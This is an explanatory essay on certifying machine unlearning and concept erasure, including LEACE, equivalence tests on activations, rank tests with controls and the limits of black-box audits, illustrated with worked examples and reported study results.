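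The reason is easiest to see with two classes. If foxes and dogs have the same mean representation, any linear score has the same average, c, in both. With a convex loss, varying the scores around c can't lower the average loss, so always answering c is at least as good. If the means differ, a probe can improve on a constant by making its scores rise slightly in the direction from the dog mean toward the fox mean.

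LEACE is also the name of a method for making the means equal:

new h = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

μ is the average representation, and the matrix Σ describes how the representations spread around it. Multiplying by Σ^−½ rescales the representations so that they spread equally in every direction. P then picks out the direction in which the class means differ, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. Among all methods that use only a linear map and a constant shift, this one makes the smallest average squared change to the representations. With two classes, it removes a single direction, even if h has 512 numbers.

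In this invented example, each representation has only two numbers:

| Photograph | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Fox 1 | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Fox 2 | (3, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Dog 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Dog 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |

Before erasure, the fox mean is (3, 0) and the dog mean is (1, 0), and a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly by the first number. LEACE replaces the first number with its overall average, so both means become (2, 0). After erasure, no linear probe gets a log loss below 0.69, which is the loss from always predicting "50 per cent fox". A probe that uses half the second number as its score has a loss of 0.77.

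A non-linear probe can square the second number, which gives 4 for both foxes and 1 for both dogs, and so tell them apart every time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) illustrates the same weakness with a similar example of two groups of two points.

Even a linear rule can recover some information here. An attacker who labels a photograph "fox" whenever the second number is above 1.5 gets three of the four labels right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Training a probe in the usual way wouldn't produce this rule, but an attacker could find it by trying different cut-offs.

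### What linear erasure leaves behind

The company has to estimate the means from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee then holds for that sample but not automatically for new data. If an auditor fits a linear probe to the same sample, the probe will perform at chance by construction, so the result provides no evidence about other photographs.

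Equal means over all photographs also don't imply equal means within a subgroup. Suppose 80 per cent of the fox photographs are outdoor ones, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Suppose also that the company has made foxes indistinguishable, on average, from other subjects both outdoors and indoors. If m_out and m_in are the mean representations of outdoor and indoor photographs, the overall means are

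foxes: 0.8 m_out + 0.2 m_in

others: 0.3 m_out + 0.7 m_in

These are equal only if m_out and m_in are equal, and then a linear probe can no longer tell outdoors from indoors. He and colleagues prove this conflict for any two associated yes-or-no labels. The company can therefore hide foxes overall or within each subgroup, but to do both it must give up the linear signal for the setting.

The conflict also showed up in practice. He and colleagues used LEACE to try to remove information about chest tubes from representations of patients' chest X-rays. Across the whole collection, an attack to detect the tubes then did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which suggests the removal worked. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the representations still revealed who had a tube. A certificate for foxes would have to state whether it covers such subgroups.

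Erasing a concept at one layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE to every layer of a language model in turn. This helps against someone who sees only the cleaned activations, but someone with the weights can skip the erasure steps and run the original network.

Protection against every possible probe is much harder, and Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable in general. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that earlier non-linear methods offer only limited guarantees. Its own guarantee requires the cleaned representation to be statistically independent of the concept, and a company would still have to show that its trained network meets that condition. According to EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a variant of LEACE that uses each example's true label can even increase the information available to non-linear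 probes.

Full erasure may also require more than retraining achieves. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, a linear probe on retrained networks recognised 91.8 per cent of the missing class's photographs on CIFAR-10 and 87.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. Although these networks had never trained on the class, they would fail a certificate that required linear probes to do no better than a constant prediction. The company might still want such a certificate for foxes, but not for Anna's photographs, where the goal is to match retraining.

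### Why "no difference found" is not "no difference"

A certificate based on retraining has to show that the unlearned and retrained networks are close. Most statistical tests, like Google's three-sample test, instead pass a model unless the data contradict the company's claim, so a model is more likely to pass when the sample is small.

On TOFU, for example, a model passes if its comparison with a retrained model gives a p-value above 0.05. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports p-values of 0.77 and 0.92 for its own method on the smallest forget set. Another method also passed, with 0.58, but only because the model had broken down. On a forget set five times as large, every method's p-value fell because unlearning was harder and the larger sample made the test more sensitive.

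Comparing intervals by eye is not enough. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared eight procedures on the same 200 deletion requests and found that several had overlapping intervals. It notes that the overlap establishes neither equivalence nor the absence of differences.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable gap, and then runs two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the true gap is m or more, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is −m or less. The model passes only if both hypotheses are rejected. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) explains that, with a 5 per cent error rate, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and m.

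For example, suppose an auditor tests a probe on 1,000 photographs for each of two independent models, and it is right about 77 per cent of the time on both. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 1000 + 0.77 × 0.23 / 1000) = 0.0188

The 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side, or about 3.1 percentage points, so the auditor can't certify equivalence within 3 points even if the two scores are identical. With a margin of 5 points, the observed gap has to be below 1.9 points. An unlearned model with no true gap would fail that test about 31 per cent of the time. Testing about 1,850 photographs per model would reduce the failure rate to 5 per cent.

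This calculation covers only the choice of photographs, but retrained networks also vary with the random seed. If their probe scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval for one unlearned and one retrained network widens to about 7.6 points on either side. Adding photographs would barely narrow it, because the seeds alone account for 7 points. Testing ten networks of each kind would narrow it to about 2.5 points. Using the same photographs for every network could narrow it a little further, because a difficult photograph tends to be difficult for all of them.

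*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* applies this method to activations. To test whether SalUn benefits from choosing which weights to change, the researchers compared it with a version that changes the same number of randomly chosen weights. They measured recovery by averaging the representations of five labelled photographs of the forgotten class and checking whether new photographs of that class fell closest to this average. Recovery scores on CIFAR-10 varied by 3 to 4 points between seeds, so they set the margin at 5 points in advance.

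| Network | Recovery, CIFAR-10 | Recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Randomly chosen weights | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn and the random version were equivalent within the margin, and both left the class far easier to recover than retraining did. On CIFAR-100, the test showed neither equivalence nor a difference between them, because the scores varied too much from class to class. The researchers estimate they would have needed about 40 classes instead of 10.

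An ordinary test can also mislead. On CIFAR-100, it found no difference between SalUn and retraining, whose average recovery scores are the same, but a linear probe recognised 92.5 per cent of the forgotten class after SalUn and 87.4 per cent after retraining. The researchers found that changing a network's late layers can bring the recovery score close to the retrained value while leaving the class just as easy to separate with a probe. A company that could choose its own measure could therefore pass without removing anything, so a certificate should require equivalence on several measures.

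A failed equivalence test does not prove a difference either. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models before and after unlearning on material that unlearning should not have affected. None of the comparisons met the criterion for equivalence. Some scores had clearly dropped, such as plot structure similarity in English, which fell from 0.98 to 0.79. In other comparisons the averages were very close, but the samples were too small and variable for the test to be informative.

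For foxes, the company might need only the half of the test that rules out a probe score well above the retrained model's. It needs both halves for Anna, because an unusually low score could also reveal that her data was in the original training set.

### A certificate that retraining failed

If a certificate is meant to show that a model is close to a retrained one, a retrained model should pass it. Yang and Yeung checked this for their own certificate. It uses the probabilities that language models give to text, not the models' activations, but the problems they found could affect certificates based on either.

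The experiment used nine open models from five families, none with more than 1.7 billion weights, and ran each with five seeds, which gave 45 cases. In each case the model learned four invented facts that it would later have to forget and four that it should keep. Several unlearning methods, applied with different settings, then produced 820 candidates in total. The retrained reference went through the same training without the four facts to be forgotten.

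Yang and Yeung measure error in nats. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 61 per cent has an error of −ln 0.61, or about 0.5 nats. The table shows how often the retrained reference met each condition of the certificate.

| Condition | Cases in which the reference passed |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the forgotten facts better than invented facts it never saw | 43 of 45 |
| Its error on the facts to keep is at most 0.5 nats | 11 of 45 |
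| After relearning the forgotten facts, its predictions on other text differ from the original model's by at most 0.5 nats | 7 of 45 |
| All three | 1 of 45 |

Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed, but the fixed thresholds were too strict for the task, so we can infer little about the unlearning methods. Even the original model, which had learned the facts to keep, met the error limit on them in only 4 cases, with a median error of 1.20 nats. When Yang and Yeung trained the original model again on the facts it had already learned, its predictions changed by more than 0.5 nats in 31 cases.

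They then set new thresholds from the reference's own results. For the tolerance, they retrained three times in one case per family and measured how far the results differed. This gave tolerances between 0.82 and 2.92 nats, depending on the family. Under the new rules, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. In the other 30, the method reported "uncertified" instead of choosing the least bad candidate.

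The new tolerance is looser for model families whose retrained models differ more. The Qwen family, whose retrained models differed most, accounted for 29 of the 38 certificates. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance to every family, only 4 certificates remained. A company could exploit this by choosing an unstable training procedure to widen its own tolerance. A certificate therefore also needs an upper limit on the tolerance, based on how much residual information would do harm.

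### How many facts and controls a test needs

A rank test checks the condition on forgotten facts. For each fact, Yang and Yeung calculate how much the candidate's error differs from that of the base model, which had learned none of the facts. They rank the forgotten facts together with control facts that no model was trained on. If the forgotten facts rank clearly lower, the test excludes the candidate because it still retains them.

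With m forgotten facts and n controls, there are C(m + n, m) equally likely ways for the forgotten facts to fall among the ranks if the candidate knows nothing about them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

1 / C(m + n, m)

With 20 candidates and an overall error rate of 5 per cent, the standard correction for multiple tests can exclude candidates only if at least one p-value is 0.05/20 (1 in 400) or less. A test with 4 facts and 4 controls has only 70 arrangements, so its p-value can't fall below 1 in 70 and it can't exclude any candidate, however much the candidate retains. This design excluded none of the 820 candidates. A test with 4 facts and 16 controls has 4,845 arrangements, and it excluded 498.

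Extra controls take little compute, because the auditor only has to run the model on them. The same arithmetic applies to a rank test on activations. If Anna had withdrawn only four photographs, an auditor who compared them with four others would approve all 20 candidates regardless of their activations.

Yang and Yeung also checked whether the 322 candidates that survived this test were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. Only 28 per cent were, within a tolerance of 0.93 nats. For the rest, either there was too little evidence that they retained the facts to rule them out, or they had moved too far in the other direction.

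The wording of the test also mattered. Some candidates closely matched the reference on the phrasings used in training, but on new phrasings their error on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned them. A certificate for activations would have the same problem if the company chose the test photographs from those it had used for unlearning.

On TOFU, the method excluded all 16 candidates with every seed, even with 40 forgotten facts and 40 controls. The retrained model can guess much about the forgotten authors from the style of the others, so its error on them is about 0.5 to 2 nats, while the error on questions that no model has seen is around 8 nats. A candidate that matched retraining perfectly would therefore still appear to remember too much. Controls can replace a retrained model only if the retain set doesn't help a model guess the forgotten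 facts.

### The limit on black-box certification

Yang and Yeung also found that in 12 of the 45 cases, a model altered to hide its knowledge could pass every check that relied only on running it. An auditor can make only a finite number of queries. If the auditor has to allow for any possible model, at least one will match a retrained model on those queries and still reveal the forgotten facts on others.

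This argument applies only to auditors who have no retrained model, can't look inside the network and know nothing about how the company made it. Yang and Yeung leave open whether an auditor could issue a certificate if they had access to the weights, knew the training procedure, had to consider only a restricted set of unlearning methods, or could choose queries at random or in response to earlier answers.

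Access to activations removes one of these restrictions, but an auditor who records them for 1,000 photographs still can't be certain what the next photograph will produce. If the auditor draws the photographs at random and keeps them secret until the company has fixed the weights, the results can support a statement about the average photograph. A proof that covers every photograph would have to start from the weights or from the procedure that produced them.

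### How the existing methods compare

| Requirement | Certified weights | Linear erasure | Equivalence tests on activations | Recovery tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File, layers and inputs | Partly: every layer and input, but for an algorithm | Partly: the treated layers, on the sample used | Yes, for the layers and kind of input tested | Partly: the tested file, without separating layers |
| Reference and tolerance | Yes | No: the target is equal means | Yes, with several retrained networks | Yes, with a model that never had the knowledge |
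| Observers | Yes: everyone | Yes: linear probes | Yes: the probes tested | Partly: the attacks tried |
| Error rates | Yes: ε and δ | Not for new data | Yes | Only with enough repeated runs |
| Later changes | Partly | No | No, unless repeated | Partly: the further training tested |
| Link to the deployed model | No | No | No | No |

Certified weights meet the most requirements, but so far only for small networks or small parts of large ones. The certificate still holds after fine-tuning and compression, as long as neither uses the forget set. Later deletions need a proof that covers the whole series of deletions. For small heads on frozen networks, Zhao and colleagues can also certify the exact file. They update their evidence as deletions arrive, and in one experiment they certified all 21 versions of a head that they checked, at about one second each. Converting the file to another format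 requires a new check.

Linear erasure supports an exact claim about a model's activations, but it doesn't compare the model with a retrained one, and training any earlier layer can make the class means differ again. Recovery tests are the most direct check on fine-tuning because they fine-tune the model themselves, but they cover fewer of the other changes.

None of the four methods links the certificate to the deployed model, but a proof of inference such as FlashProve could supply that link for any of them.

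Equivalence tests could cover more of the list if the auditor compared the unlearned and retrained networks' activations again after agreed changes, such as compressing both networks to 8 bits or briefly training them on the retain set. The company might then be able to certify that, at four named layers of one file, linear probes trained on 100 labelled foxes recognise new foxes at most 5 percentage points more often than in networks retrained with stated settings. The test would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a model that exceeds this limit. The certificate would hold before and after the agreed changes, but would lapse after any other change to the weights.

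The auditor would need perhaps ten retrained networks for this, and a company that can train them could deploy one of them instead. The expense makes more sense for approving an unlearning method that the company will use for many requests. But the certificate would then describe the method's usual results, and the company would still need evidence about the specific network it deploys.
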